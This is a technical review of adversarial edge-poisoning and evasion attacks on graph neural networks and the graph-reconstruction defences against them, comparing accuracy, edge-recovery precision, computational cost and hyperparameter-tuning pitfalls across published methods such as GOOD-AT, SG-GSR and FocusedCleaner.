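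When PGD changed 15% of Cora's edges, GOOD-AT reached 73.4% accuracy with five detectors and 76.8% with 20. Under the eight evasion attacks in the collection, it scored between 54 and 58 on the RAUC scale, where a model that kept the GCN's clean accuracy at every budget would score 61.

GOOD-AT needs a clean graph, so Li and colleagues use a different method against poisoning. A network that uses only features predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes. The defender then cuts the edges between the original training nodes and the test nodes, and trains a GNN on the test nodes with the most confident predictions. This method relies on another regularity, which is that common poisoning attacks concentrate their changes around the labelled nodes. It scored 45 to 47 under the poisoning attacks, well above the other defences except under the attack designed for GCN-SVD, which does little harm to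 other models.

None of the attacks in the collection was designed for these two defences, so Li and colleagues attacked GOOD-AT themselves. In one version, the attacker used only edges that the detectors accepted. In the other, a penalty discouraged the attacker from using edges that looked suspicious. Both restrictions made the attack much weaker, even against an undefended GCN. Spreading poisoned edges away from the labelled nodes got around the other defence but also made the attack much less effective.

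Li and colleagues propose a general trade-off based on these results. The more an attacker's edges differ from genuine ones, the more damage they do, but the easier they are to detect. Node x in the six-node graph fits this pattern, and so does TDGIA when the attacker adds HAO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the hypothesis, which also assumes an ideal detector.

GCN-SVD's developers designed an adaptive attack on their own defence, but it did much less damage than the one Mujkanovic and colleagues later found. So when an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor. QUGIA shows that a new attack can be both harder to detect and more damaging than an older one. This doesn't disprove the hypothesis, since even the best possible attack may have to give up some power to avoid detection. But even if the trade-off exists, it may offer little protection,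 because an attacker can make up for weaker nodes by injecting more of them.

### Attacking a combination of reconstructions

De2GNN combines reconstructions with attention, unlike GOOD-AT and the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked. Its published tests used only Metattack, which normally optimises its changes against a simplified GCN, so they don't show how De2GNN would perform against an attacker who knew about its two graphs and attention weights.

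The results on Cora suggest which combinations might help. The poisoning attack designed for GNNGuard lowered GCN-Jaccard's score to 13, well below its score of 23 under the attack designed for GCN-Jaccard itself. Both defences rely on feature similarity, so one attack can defeat both. The poisoning attack designed for GCN-SVD left every other model in the table with a score of at least 47, so a feature-based reconstruction could survive an attack that ruins a low-rank one. But these attacks each targeted one defence, and an attacker who knew about the combination would try to defeat both reconstructions.

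In the six-node graph, suppose x has the feature −5 and edges to nodes 1 and 2. A reconstruction that keeps edges in triangles keeps x connected and gives node 1 an average of −0.5. A reconstruction that deletes edges between nodes whose features differ by more than 4 disconnects x and gives node 1 an average of 1. An equal mix of the two gives 0.25, so node 1 stays in class A. The attacker can change node 1's class by raising the attention weight on the triangle reconstruction above two thirds. With softmax, this takes a score lead of just over ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

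Alternatively, the attacker can inject two nodes with the feature −2 and link both to nodes 1 and 2. Their edges form triangles and pass the feature filter, so both reconstructions give node 1 an average of −0.2. This attack needs two injected nodes instead of one, but no attention weights can then put node 1 back in class A.

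## The cost in clean accuracy and computation

The defence deletes genuine edges and uses computing time even if no attack ever comes. Whether it is worth using depends on how much accuracy it loses on a clean graph, how much it preserves under attack, and how likely an attack is.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The De2GNN paper, *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, reports accuracy on Cora both without an attack and with Metattack changing 25% of the edges. The last column gives the probability of this attack above which the defence is more accurate on average than an undefended GCN.

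| Method | Clean | Under attack | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.4 | 45.7 | – |
| GCN-SVD | 74.0 | 64.5 | 33% |
| De2GNN | 82.4 | 75.4 | 3% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 84.6 | 72.3 | 0% |

GCN-SVD loses 9.4 points of accuracy on the clean graph and gains 18.8 under attack. If the attack has probability p, the defence raises expected accuracy when 18.8p exceeds 9.4(1 − p), that is, when p is above one third. De2GNN loses only one point on the clean graph, so even a small risk of attack justifies it. GCN-Jaccard loses nothing there, although it lost 1.4 points on clean Cora in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The calculation covers a single attack budget. A weaker attack would raise the break-even probability, so a fair test measures accuracy at several budgets.

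Some papers instead report the drop in accuracy under attack, which can be misleading. In experiments from *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), SLAPS, which builds a new graph from the node features, scored 75.1% on clean Cora and 75.0% under Metattack. But on the clean graph it was 10 points less accurate than SuperGAT, an attention-based GNN.

A defence can also lower accuracy both with and without an attack. In and colleagues built two product graphs from Amazon reviews, with an edge between products that the same user had reviewed. To imitate fraud, they added 100 fake reviewers, who copied existing reviews onto randomly chosen products. RSGNN, a feature-based defence that had come second on Cora under Metattack, scored 81.8% on the graph of garden products without fraud and 76.3% with it, compared with 86.0% and 81.8% for SuperGAT. This was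 a weak attack because the fake reviewers did not optimise their choices, but real fraud may look more like it than like Metattack.

### Why most deletions can be wrong

Precision is the share of deleted edges that are false, and recall is the share of false edges that the defender deletes. A filter can have high recall and low precision because genuine edges usually far outnumber false ones.

Suppose a graph has 5,000 genuine edges and 250 false ones, and a filter removes 90% of the false edges and 10% of the genuine ones. It deletes 225 false edges and 500 genuine ones, so only 31% of the edges it deletes are false. With the same removal rates, that share rises under a heavier attack and falls to zero when there is no attack.

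| False edges in the graph | False edges deleted | Genuine edges deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 225 | 500 | 31% |
| 1,250 | 1,125 | 500 | 69% |

To reach 90% precision with 250 false edges, the filter could delete at most 25 genuine edges, or 0.5% of them. Despite its low precision, the filter reduces the share of false edges in the graph from 4.8% to 0.6%, which may be all that a classifier needs. It would be much less useful to an investigator who checks each deleted edge by hand, since more than two thirds of those edges would be genuine.

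### Does better edge recovery improve classification?

Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *FocusedCleaner*, set out to recover the original edges and then measured whether this helped a GCN. Their method deletes one edge at a time:

1. Train a simplified GNN on the current graph.
2. Find likely victims of the attack. One version looks for nodes whose predicted classes differ from those of their neighbours, and another looks for nodes with improbable edges.
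3. Among the edges of these nodes, delete the one whose removal should most reduce the model's error, and start again.

They measure recovery by the effective sanitation ratio (ESR), which is the number of false edges deleted divided by the number of edges that are false, deleted or both. In the example with 250 false edges, it is 225/750 = 30%. They also report the F1 score, another common combination of precision and recall, and note that it follows a similar trend. This agreement is not independent evidence, because F1 always equals 2 × ESR / (1 + ESR).

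In a controlled test on Cora, Metattack made 506 changes, and the false edges were then deleted one by one. The GCN's accuracy rose until it roughly matched its accuracy on the clean graph. A second test fixed the number of deletions and varied how many were false edges. Accuracy again rose with ESR. But each correct deletion in this test also spared a genuine edge, so the test doesn't show whether removing false edges or keeping genuine ones mattered more.

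The results for the complete method help to separate them. This method always deletes 10% of the edges in the poisoned graph. If nearly all of Metattack's changes are added edges, as Zhu and colleagues observed, the published ESR values imply roughly the following precision and recall on Cora.

| Attack budget | ESR | Precision | Recall | False edges left | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
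| 5% | 36.0 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 83.6 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 68 | 75 | 128 | 81.1 |
| 15% | 52.3 | 79 | 61 | 299 | 76.0 |
| 25% | 39.7 | 85 | 43 | 727 | 66.0 |

As the budget increases, precision rises and accuracy falls. Accuracy follows the number of false edges left in the graph much more closely than ESR. At the 5% budget, the method deletes about 320 genuine edges, yet the GCN is about as accurate as GCNs usually are on clean Cora. Leaving a false edge in the graph appears to harm this classifier more than deleting a genuine one.

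Small differences in recovery are also a poor guide to accuracy. At the 10% budget, the version that compares predicted classes had an ESR 10.8 points higher than the version that looks for improbable edges, but its accuracy was only 1.8 points higher. At 15%, the first version's ESR was 3.3 points higher, but its accuracy was half a point lower.

Larger differences do matter. GASOLINE, an earlier method, changes whichever edges most improve classification, and it mostly adds edges. In a test on poisoned Cora, it deleted no false edges and reached 62.3% accuracy, while a version that could only delete edges had an ESR of 27.7% and reached 74.1% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that recovering the clean graph may work better than searching for a useful one. KCES is a counterexample, since it reached high accuracy even though many of the edges it deleted must have been genuine.

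Deletion is riskier on a graph without features. On Polblogs, after an attack called MinMax had changed 5% of the edges, the delete-only version of GASOLINE lowered a GCN's accuracy from 89.0% to 71.4%.

The defender must also decide how many edges to delete. ESR was highest when the number of deletions matched the number of false edges, which the defender doesn't know. Zhu and colleagues fixed the share of edges deleted at 10%, partly because people may have to check the results. Deleting more edges eventually caught over 80% of the false ones at every attack budget, but each further deletion helped less.

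### How many genuine edges SG-GSR removes

SG-GSR, the defence that In and colleagues propose, deliberately discards many genuine edges to get a small graph that it can trust:

1. Score each edge by the similarity of its endpoints' features and by the similarity of their node2vec representations, which come from random walks.
2. Keep only the edges that rank high on both scores.
3. Add edges between nodes that have similar features or similar node2vec representations and also similar predicted classes.
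4. Train SuperGAT on this graph to classify nodes and to give low attention weights to unlikely edges.
5. Apply the trained model to the whole attacked graph.

When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges and the method kept 40% of the attacked graph's edges, about 95% of the kept edges were genuine. If the attack added 981 edges and deleted 287, as in Jin and colleagues' measurements, the method would keep about 2,190 genuine edges and 115 false ones. It would remove about 2,590 genuine edges and 870 false ones, so about three quarters of the removed edges would be genuine.

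Even so, this step accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The table shows results on Cora after In and colleagues added each part. Its figures differ slightly from their main results.

| Version | Clean | Metattack, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 84.3 | 62.6 |
| With the trusted subgraph | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| With the subgraph and random extra edges | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| With the subgraph and chosen extra edges | 84.6 | 82.1 |
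| Complete SG-GSR | 85.5 | 83.4 |

Another test measures the harm from missing edges more directly. In and colleagues trained a GCN on three versions of Cora and tested each model on the clean graph. The model trained on the clean graph scored 83.8%, the one trained on the trusted subgraph 81.5%, and the one trained on the attacked graph 43.2%. Training without a large share of the edges lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while training on the attacked graph lowered it by more than 40.

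### Which nodes lose most

Nodes with few genuine edges are more likely to lose all of them. If SG-GSR keeps each genuine edge independently with a probability of 46%, the share calculated above, a node with two genuine edges has a 29% chance of losing both, while a node with ten has a 0.2% chance of losing them all.

In and colleagues found that edges of high-degree nodes dominated the trusted subgraph, so the model learned too little about other nodes. Their remedy, which is part of the complete SG-GSR, groups edges by the degrees of both endpoints and gives each group its own term in the training objective. The table shows accuracy on Cora for nodes above and below the median degree.

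| Graph | Training by degree | High-degree nodes | Low-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| Clean | Yes | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Metattack | No | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| Metattack | Yes | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| Metattack and noisy features | No | 73.7 | 56.9 |
| Metattack and noisy features | Yes | 76.0 | 61.3 |

Without the remedy, Metattack lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on high-degree nodes and 5.6 points on low-degree nodes. The remedy helped both groups by about the same amount, so the gap under Metattack stayed at about six points. When the features were also noisy, the remedy narrowed the gap slightly.

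The De2GNN paper found a similar but smaller effect when it compared all nodes with those that have at most five edges. On Cora under Metattack, a GCN scored 45.7% on all nodes and 44.0% on the low-degree ones. On the clean graph, it scored 83.4% and 83.2%. GCN-Jaccard scored 72.3% and 71.4% under attack.

These comparisons understate the inequality because low-degree nodes make up most of the graph and so dominate the overall average. If 80% of the nodes have at most five edges, a one-point gap between them and the average means a five-point gap between them and the remaining 20%. On the attacked PubMed graph, however, the GCN, GCN-SVD and De2GNN were all slightly more accurate on low-degree nodes than on the whole graph.

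Overall accuracy can therefore look acceptable to an operator even though new users, who have few links, get much worse predictions than established users.

### How defences rank on text graphs

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* compares a wider range of models, including ordinary GNNs, defended GNNs and large language models that receive graph data, on ten datasets of papers, web pages, social-network posts and products. In its poisoning tests, the model has access to all nodes during training. Its evasion tests use nodes the model has never seen, so that a defence can't succeed by memorising the clean graph.

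The benchmark ranks models both by accuracy under attack and by the drop from clean accuracy, then averages the ranks over the datasets. The order changes with the type of attack:

| Attack | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, edges changed | GNNGuard, some language models | LLaGA, a language model that relies on graph representations |
| Poisoning, edges changed | EvenNet, APPNP, GPR-GNN, Pro-GNN | LLaGA |
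| Evasion, text replaced | GCN, GAT | GNNGuard, some language models |
| Poisoning, text replaced | Most GNNs, with or without a defence | Language models |

APPNP and GPR-GNN spread information over several steps, as PageRank does. Their good results suggest that a defender should test a GNN with a different propagation rule before trying reconstruction. The amount of computation Pro-GNN needs remains a serious limitation, according to the benchmark.

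GNNGuard did much better than in many earlier studies because the benchmark computed its features with RoBERTa, a language model, instead of counting words. Better features make a similarity filter more accurate. But the attacker in the main tests optimised the edge changes against a GCN that used word counts, so this ranking doesn't show how well GNNGuard would do against an attacker who used the same features as the defender.

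According to the benchmark, weak attacks also produce misleading rankings. If one model falls from 85% to 82% and another from 80% to 79%, the first still ranks higher, although it lost three times as much accuracy. To avoid this, the main poisoning tests used a budget of 30% of the edges. This large budget separates the models well but may exaggerate the benefit of a defence for someone who expects a small attack.

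Average ranks don't show how far apart two models are. The benchmark also leaves out datasets on which a model failed to run, so a method that runs out of memory on large graphs is ranked only on the smaller ones.

### Do rebuilt graphs help without an attack?

If a rebuilt graph also improved accuracy on clean data, the operator would have a reason to use it even when an attack was unlikely. Zheng and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they removed the learned graphs from existing methods or when they added such graphs to four ordinary GNNs. They attribute the gains reported for such methods mainly to the pretrained node representations used to build the new graph.

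One exception appeared on artificial graphs with low homophily, where a GCN on a graph built from the raw features beat a GCN on the original graph. Homophily in these experiments ranged from 0 to 1, and each new graph joined every node to the five nodes with the most similar representations. A plain neural network using the same raw features did about as well as the GCN on the new graph, so the benefit came from avoiding the original edges. When the representations already included information from dissimilar neighbours, the new graph did worse than the original.

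These results fit the SG-GSR ablation, in which the trusted subgraph raised accuracy by 0.1 points on clean Cora and by 18 points under Metattack. Zheng and colleagues' theoretical limit applies to graphs built entirely from representations, whereas SG-GSR and GCN-Jaccard start from the given edges, most of which are genuine and can contain information that the features lack. Removing false edges can therefore improve accuracy a great deal under attack but hardly at all on clean graphs.

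A useful experiment therefore needs two controls, a network that ignores the edges and the same defence without its rebuilt graph. If the complete defence doesn't beat both, the reconstruction isn't worth the extra computation.

### Memory and running time

Methods that learn a weight for every pair of nodes need a dense N × N matrix. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 25 MB for the 2,485-node version of Cora, 1.6 GB for PubMed and 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv. Training needs several such matrices for gradients and intermediate results, and eight of them for PubMed would not fit on a 12 GB graphics card. Pro-GNN ran out of memory on PubMed when In and colleagues tested it on a card of that size. Jin and colleagues did report PubMed results, so the limit depends on the hardware.

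Running time grows faster than memory for some methods. A full singular value decomposition takes time roughly proportional to N³, so one on PubMed takes about 500 times as long as one on Cora. Pro-GNN did not finish within 24 hours on the two Amazon review graphs, which have fewer than 9,000 nodes each.

The next table combines the training times that In and colleagues measured on Cora with the accuracies from their main results. An epoch is one round of training.

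| Method | Seconds per epoch | Clean | Metattack, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAPS | 0.023 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| SuperGAT | 0.035 | 85.4 | 62.6 |
| SG-GSR | 0.057 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| RSGNN | 0.114 | 85.1 | 81.8 |
| CoGSL | 1.024 | 80.2 | 63.6 |
| Pro-GNN | 3.565 | 82.9 | 70.7 |
| GEN | 8.748 | 83.9 | 67.4 |

The three slowest methods are also less accurate under attack than SG-GSR, RSGNN and SLAPS, so more computation didn't bring better protection here. But times per epoch don't account for preparation or the number of epochs. On Cora, SG-GSR needs another 23 seconds to compute its node2vec representations, as long as about 400 epochs of training. This step takes 219 seconds on PubMed. It runs only once per graph, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

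FocusedCleaner avoids searching every pair of nodes, but it retrains its GNN after each deletion. Deleting 10% of the edges takes more than 500 rounds of training on Cora and more than 4,000 on PubMed.

Training and predicting with M reconstructions and one GNN for each takes about M times as much computation as with a single graph, plus the computation needed to build the graphs. De2GNN trains three GNNs, including the temporary one that helps it add edges. Building its feature graph directly also requires comparing all pairs of nodes, about 194 million for PubMed, although it has to store only a few neighbours per node.

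Voting takes even more computation. If one model trains for 200 epochs at 0.035 seconds each, it finishes in seven seconds, but training 1,000 of them one after another takes almost two hours, even on a graph as small as Cora. An operator with enough hardware could shorten the wait by training the models in parallel, but the total computation would be the same.

### Settings chosen for each attack

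Most of these defences have a threshold that sets how many edges to delete, and the way researchers choose it can hide part of the cost. Suppose a filter has two settings:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 84 | 60 |
| Strong filter | 80 | 78 |

A paper that tunes the filter separately for each column can report 84% and 78%, but no single setting achieves both. An operator who doesn't know whether the graph is poisoned has to choose one row.

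SG-GSR's published settings keep every edge on clean Cora, but under Metattack they keep only the half that connect nodes with the most similar features. In and colleagues don't say which data they used to choose these settings. The difference may be legitimate, because a defender against poisoning can try several thresholds on the graph they have and keep the one that works best on labelled validation nodes. That procedure could select a weak filter for a clean graph and a strong one for a poisoned graph, even if the defender doesn't know whether the graph has been poisoned.

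Tuning on attacked validation data is harder to justify in two other cases. In an evasion attack, the defender sets the threshold before the attack happens, so tuning on attacked examples assumes the defender can predict the attack. In a targeted attack, the validation nodes are informative only if the attacker has also targeted some of them. If the researcher attacks the validation nodes the same way as the test nodes, the defender gets a sample of the attack that a real operator wouldn't have.

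Unequal tuning can also exaggerate a new method's lead. The De2GNN paper tried 11 values for one threshold and five for another (55 combinations) but ran the competing defences with their default settings. De2GNN's lead of 0.9 to 3.1 points over the better of GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD on each dataset could partly come from the extra tuning.

The search also adds computation. Trying every combination of the candidate values that In and colleagues list for six of SG-GSR's settings would require 17,500 training runs. At 200 epochs per run, they would take about 55 hours on Cora, compared with 11 seconds to train the final model once.
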